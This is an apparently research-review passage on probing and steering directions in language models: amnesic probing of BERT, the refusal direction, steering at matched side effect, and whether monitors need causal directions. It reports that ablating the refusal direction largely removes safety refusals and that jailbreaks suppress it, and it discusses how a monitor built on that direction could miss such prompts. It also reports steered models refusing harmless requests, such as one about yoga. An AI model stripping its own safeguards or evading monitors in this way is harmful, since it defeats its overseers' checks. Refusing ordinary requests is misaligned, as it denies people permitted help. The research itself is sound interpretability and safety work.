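Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, a 2018 language model, needs grammatical information to predict words. They trained linear classifiers to predict a property from the last layer's states, removed the directions those classifiers used, and repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

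Any large change to the states could hurt prediction, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives accuracies in percent. The input included the word to be predicted, and BERT predicted 94% of words correctly with no directions removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
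|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but removing them did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. Their results are less clear for hidden words, which BERT was trained to predict. Removing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy on these words by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use the boundaries a little.

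The random control also shows how much of the damage was unrelated to grammar. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. For grammatical relations, removing random directions did almost as much harm as removing the targeted ones.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, running from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE removes all linearly readable information about the property, with a mathematical guarantee. These are the word-prediction accuracies:

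| Removal | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Original method | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, as many as the original method | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |

In two of the three cases, the original method did less damage than random removal, so it provides no evidence that BERT uses the property. But the random control was unfair to the method. For grammatical relations, the control removed 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space, which leaves nothing. The 779 trained directions must overlap, so removing them probably left more of the state intact.

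The precise methods remove at most 45 directions and lower accuracy by 4 to 29 points, while removing as many random directions lowers it by less than half a point. BERT therefore seems to use these properties, but much less than the first experiment suggested. However, this comparison matches only the number of directions removed, not how much the states vary along them. Class averages probably differ along directions where the states vary a lot, and removing those disturbs the model more than removing random ones.

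### The refusal direction

The best-known direction that passes both addition and removal tests is the one for refusal, which is when a chat model declines a harmful request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). For each model, they computed differences between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then used validation prompts to choose the layer and token whose direction controlled refusal best.

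Removing the refusal direction at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. The test prompts were separate from those used to find and choose the direction.

This is strong evidence that the direction influences refusal, but refusing a request is different from recognizing it as harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

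Refusal may also involve several directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests and of questions with missing information. Most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for clarification.

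Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Experiments that added directions had not shown this difference.

### Probing and steering at equal side effect

A fair steering comparison between two directions uses strengths that disturb unrelated text equally. Suppose that, at the same vector length, direction A raises the log-odds of the desired answer by 0.6 and direction B by 0.4, but A disturbs unrelated text four times as much. For small pushes, the effect is proportional to the strength, and the disturbance is proportional to the square of the strength. Halving A's strength makes the disturbances equal and reduces A's effect to 0.3, so B is the better steering direction.

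Sadeghi and Becker applied this principle to the family of directions between the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference. They measured the side effect as

$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $N$ is a set of 200 neutral sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero if steering leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they diverge. For each model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker fixed one small value of $K$ and read off every direction's steering effect at that value.

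The best probe was not the best steering direction for truthfulness or sentiment in any of the three models. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, and probing with $\lambda$ between $\tau$ and $3\tau$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a direction closer to the mean difference. In the layer sweep, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not increase truthfulness. In four of the 59, the ranges of near-best directions for probing and steering overlapped.

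In the earlier two-number example, the discriminant (1, −0.8) has a negative weight on $h_2$ only to cancel noise. Steering with the same vector lowers $h_2$, although $h_2$ has the same average in both classes. Sadeghi and Becker tested the prediction that only the part of a steering vector along the mean difference has an effect. This prediction located the best steering directions in all six cases, but underestimated how well many directions steered, especially in Gemma.

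The size of the gap was less stable. In the main experiment, the probe and the steering intervention used different texts, so Sadeghi and Becker repeated it with matching texts. The table gives each steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. "Near-best probe" is the direction at $\lambda=\tau$. Sadeghi and Becker chose the "best steering direction" on one held-out set and measured its effect on another.

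| Concept | Model | Near-best probe: main texts | Near-best probe: matched texts | Best steering direction: main texts | Best steering direction: matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
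| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27% to 56% with the main texts, but this advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma with matched texts. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts made the near-best probe steer better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference became much weaker. Whether an intermediate direction worked best also depended on the layer and on whether the intervention added a vector or rotated the state. With matched texts, the best direction for probing still differed from the best direction for steering in all six cases. These results come from three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and one dataset per concept.

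### Two mistaken conclusions

A researcher who used steering to validate probes could reject one that predicts well. For example, LLaMA's near-best truthfulness probe has an AUROC of 0.960 but steers only a fifth as well as the mean-difference direction.

Steering can also be weak because the model already shows the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b towards 53 traits and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 100. Nine traits of AI agents, such as resourcefulness and curiosity, gained an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 21.4 and 11.3 for general traits such as sarcasm. The agent traits all scored at least 70 without steering, which left little room for an increase. Subtracting the steering vector would be a better test of such traits.

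The opposite mistake is to assume that a direction represents the concept because it steers well. Steering with Gemma's mean-difference vector for truthfulness raised the log-likelihood of true answers relative to the best false ones by 0.56, which multiplies their relative likelihood by 1.75. But the same vector had an AUROC of only 0.596 as a probe, so a company that chose it for its steering effect and used it as a monitor would detect truthfulness barely better than chance.

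### Random directions and independent outcomes

A model that is nearly undecided between answers may change its answer after steering in any direction, so a steering experiment needs a comparison with random directions that have the same side effect. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards "unknown", a direction computed by subtracting the mean activation on questions that a model answered correctly at least once in six attempts from the mean activation on questions that it never answered correctly.

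On wrong answers that the models rarely repeated, steering along the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, respectively. Steering along random directions raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points.

Steering with the "unknown" direction also corrected some wrong answers to questions that a model had answered correctly in another attempt. It corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of them in the three models, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These figures are imprecise because there were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, and they are not good evidence that the "unknown" direction helped the models recall facts.

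Two interventions with matched $K$ can still differ in how much they disrupt the model's other abilities. Sadeghi and Becker measured $K$ only at the next token of neutral sentences, so an intervention could pass this check and still damage long answers or arithmetic, which researchers can test separately.

The outcome should also be independent of the texts and scores that produced the direction. A probe's own score is useless as the outcome because adding its direction raises that score by definition. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker measured the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after "Overall, the experience was". A vector that merely made words like "great" more likely would pass this test. In a stronger test, people would rate complete reviews without knowing which came from the steered model.

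Their truthfulness measure has a similar limit. If a false answer's log-likelihood is 2 higher than the true one's, an improvement of 0.56 still leaves the false answer more likely. Counting correct answers on a different dataset would show whether steering makes the model more accurate. Arditi and colleagues measured outcomes less closely tied to their direction, since they checked responses for typical refusal phrases and used a separate safety classifier to judge whether the content was harmful.

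### Many vectors can have the same effect

Even a well-controlled steering result doesn't identify a unique direction. In the invented model with log-odds $2h_1+h_2$, adding any one of (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5) or (0, 2, 0) raises the log-odds by 2. Yet the second vector has a cosine of only 0.20 with the first, and the third is perpendicular to the first.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For a small push $\alpha v$, the model's logits (the scores it converts into next-token probabilities) change by approximately $\alpha Jv$. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the hidden state. If $Jv_0=0$ for some vector $v_0$, then

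$$J(v+v_0)=Jv$$

and $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect on the output. Any multiple of $v_0$ works as well, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent.

The proof assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for this linear approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to distinguish different levels of the trait, and that at least some pushes affect the output. The researcher works at one layer and places no further constraints on the vector. The proof also needs a nonzero $v_0$ that has no effect on the output, which is harder to guarantee. $J$ has far more rows than columns, so a $v_0$ with exactly zero effect may not exist. $J$ also varies between prompts, so a vector with no effect on the output for one prompt may have an effect for another.

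Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements don't provide the missing evidence. They found that Llama-3.1-8B's states for 200 prompts varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. But 200 states can vary along at most 199 directions in any model, and moving a state along a direction where it normally doesn't vary may still change the output. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones that $J$ ignores.

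In their behavioural tests, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector hardly changed how strongly classifiers rated five traits, such as formality. However, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering did, whereas a true $v_0$ would not change them at all. Replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more, as they point out, but it also moves the state about $\sqrt2$ times as far. That difference in distance alone would make the change from adding a perpendicular vector 0.71 times the change from replacement, and in Qwen2.5-3B the measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

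The experiments therefore support a narrower claim, which is also easier to prove, that many vectors appear to have the same effect when researchers measure only one trait. If the outcome is a single number, such as the log-odds of refusing, adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $v$ to the activations changes it by about $\alpha\,g^\top v$, where $g$ is the outcome's gradient. In 4,096 dimensions, $v$ can therefore vary along 4,095 independent directions with almost no change in the measured effect. Joad and colleagues' 11 refusal directions may be an example.

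A vector can therefore produce the expected behaviour without being the concept's direction. Steering can still work, and probes with different weights can still give different scores. In the three-number model, adding (0, 0, 5) to a probe's weights changes its scores whenever $h_3$ varies, even though adding it to a steering vector has no effect on the answer.

### Whether a monitor needs a causal direction

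Some researchers judge whether something is a representation by whether it has a causal effect on the model's behaviour. Elazar and colleagues argue that probe accuracy alone cannot support conclusions about that behaviour. Their phrase-boundary results illustrate the risk. The probe identified phrase boundaries with 85% accuracy, which could easily have led to the claim that BERT relies on them when it predicts a visible word.

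Others hold that a monitor only needs to make reliable predictions. The probe for sleeper agents worked even though there was no evidence that its direction caused the misbehaviour. In their "weak hope", Cooney and colleagues explicitly allow a lie detector to respond to something that merely accompanies lying.

The two views conflict mainly over what happens when conditions change. A trace that the model doesn't use can disappear, for example after further training, without any change in behaviour, and the monitor would then miss the misbehaviour. If the behaviour depends on a direction, suppressing that direction should also change the behaviour. This is a reason to prefer causal directions for monitoring, but they aren't always better. Arditi and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction. A monitor that used this direction to detect harmful requests could miss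 the same prompts that the model fails to refuse, while a separate harmfulness direction might still detect them.

A claim about how a model works requires a causal test, because held-out accuracy isn't enough to support it. The test is optional for a probe used as a monitor, where accuracy on the kinds of text it will monitor matters more.

A system can also use one direction to choose which questions to steer and another to steer them. Sadeghi and Becker chose questions with a probe and steered with the mean difference. Steering every question towards "unknown" made their models abstain on 7%, 3% and 1% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Steering only the questions selected by the probe reduced these losses to 2%, 0.8% and 0.6%, and kept 65%, 84% and 95% of the additional abstentions on uncertain errors. Selecting questions by the model's uncertainty about the first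 token of its answer worked about as well, keeping 90%, 76% and 98% of those abstentions with similar or slightly greater losses of correct answers.
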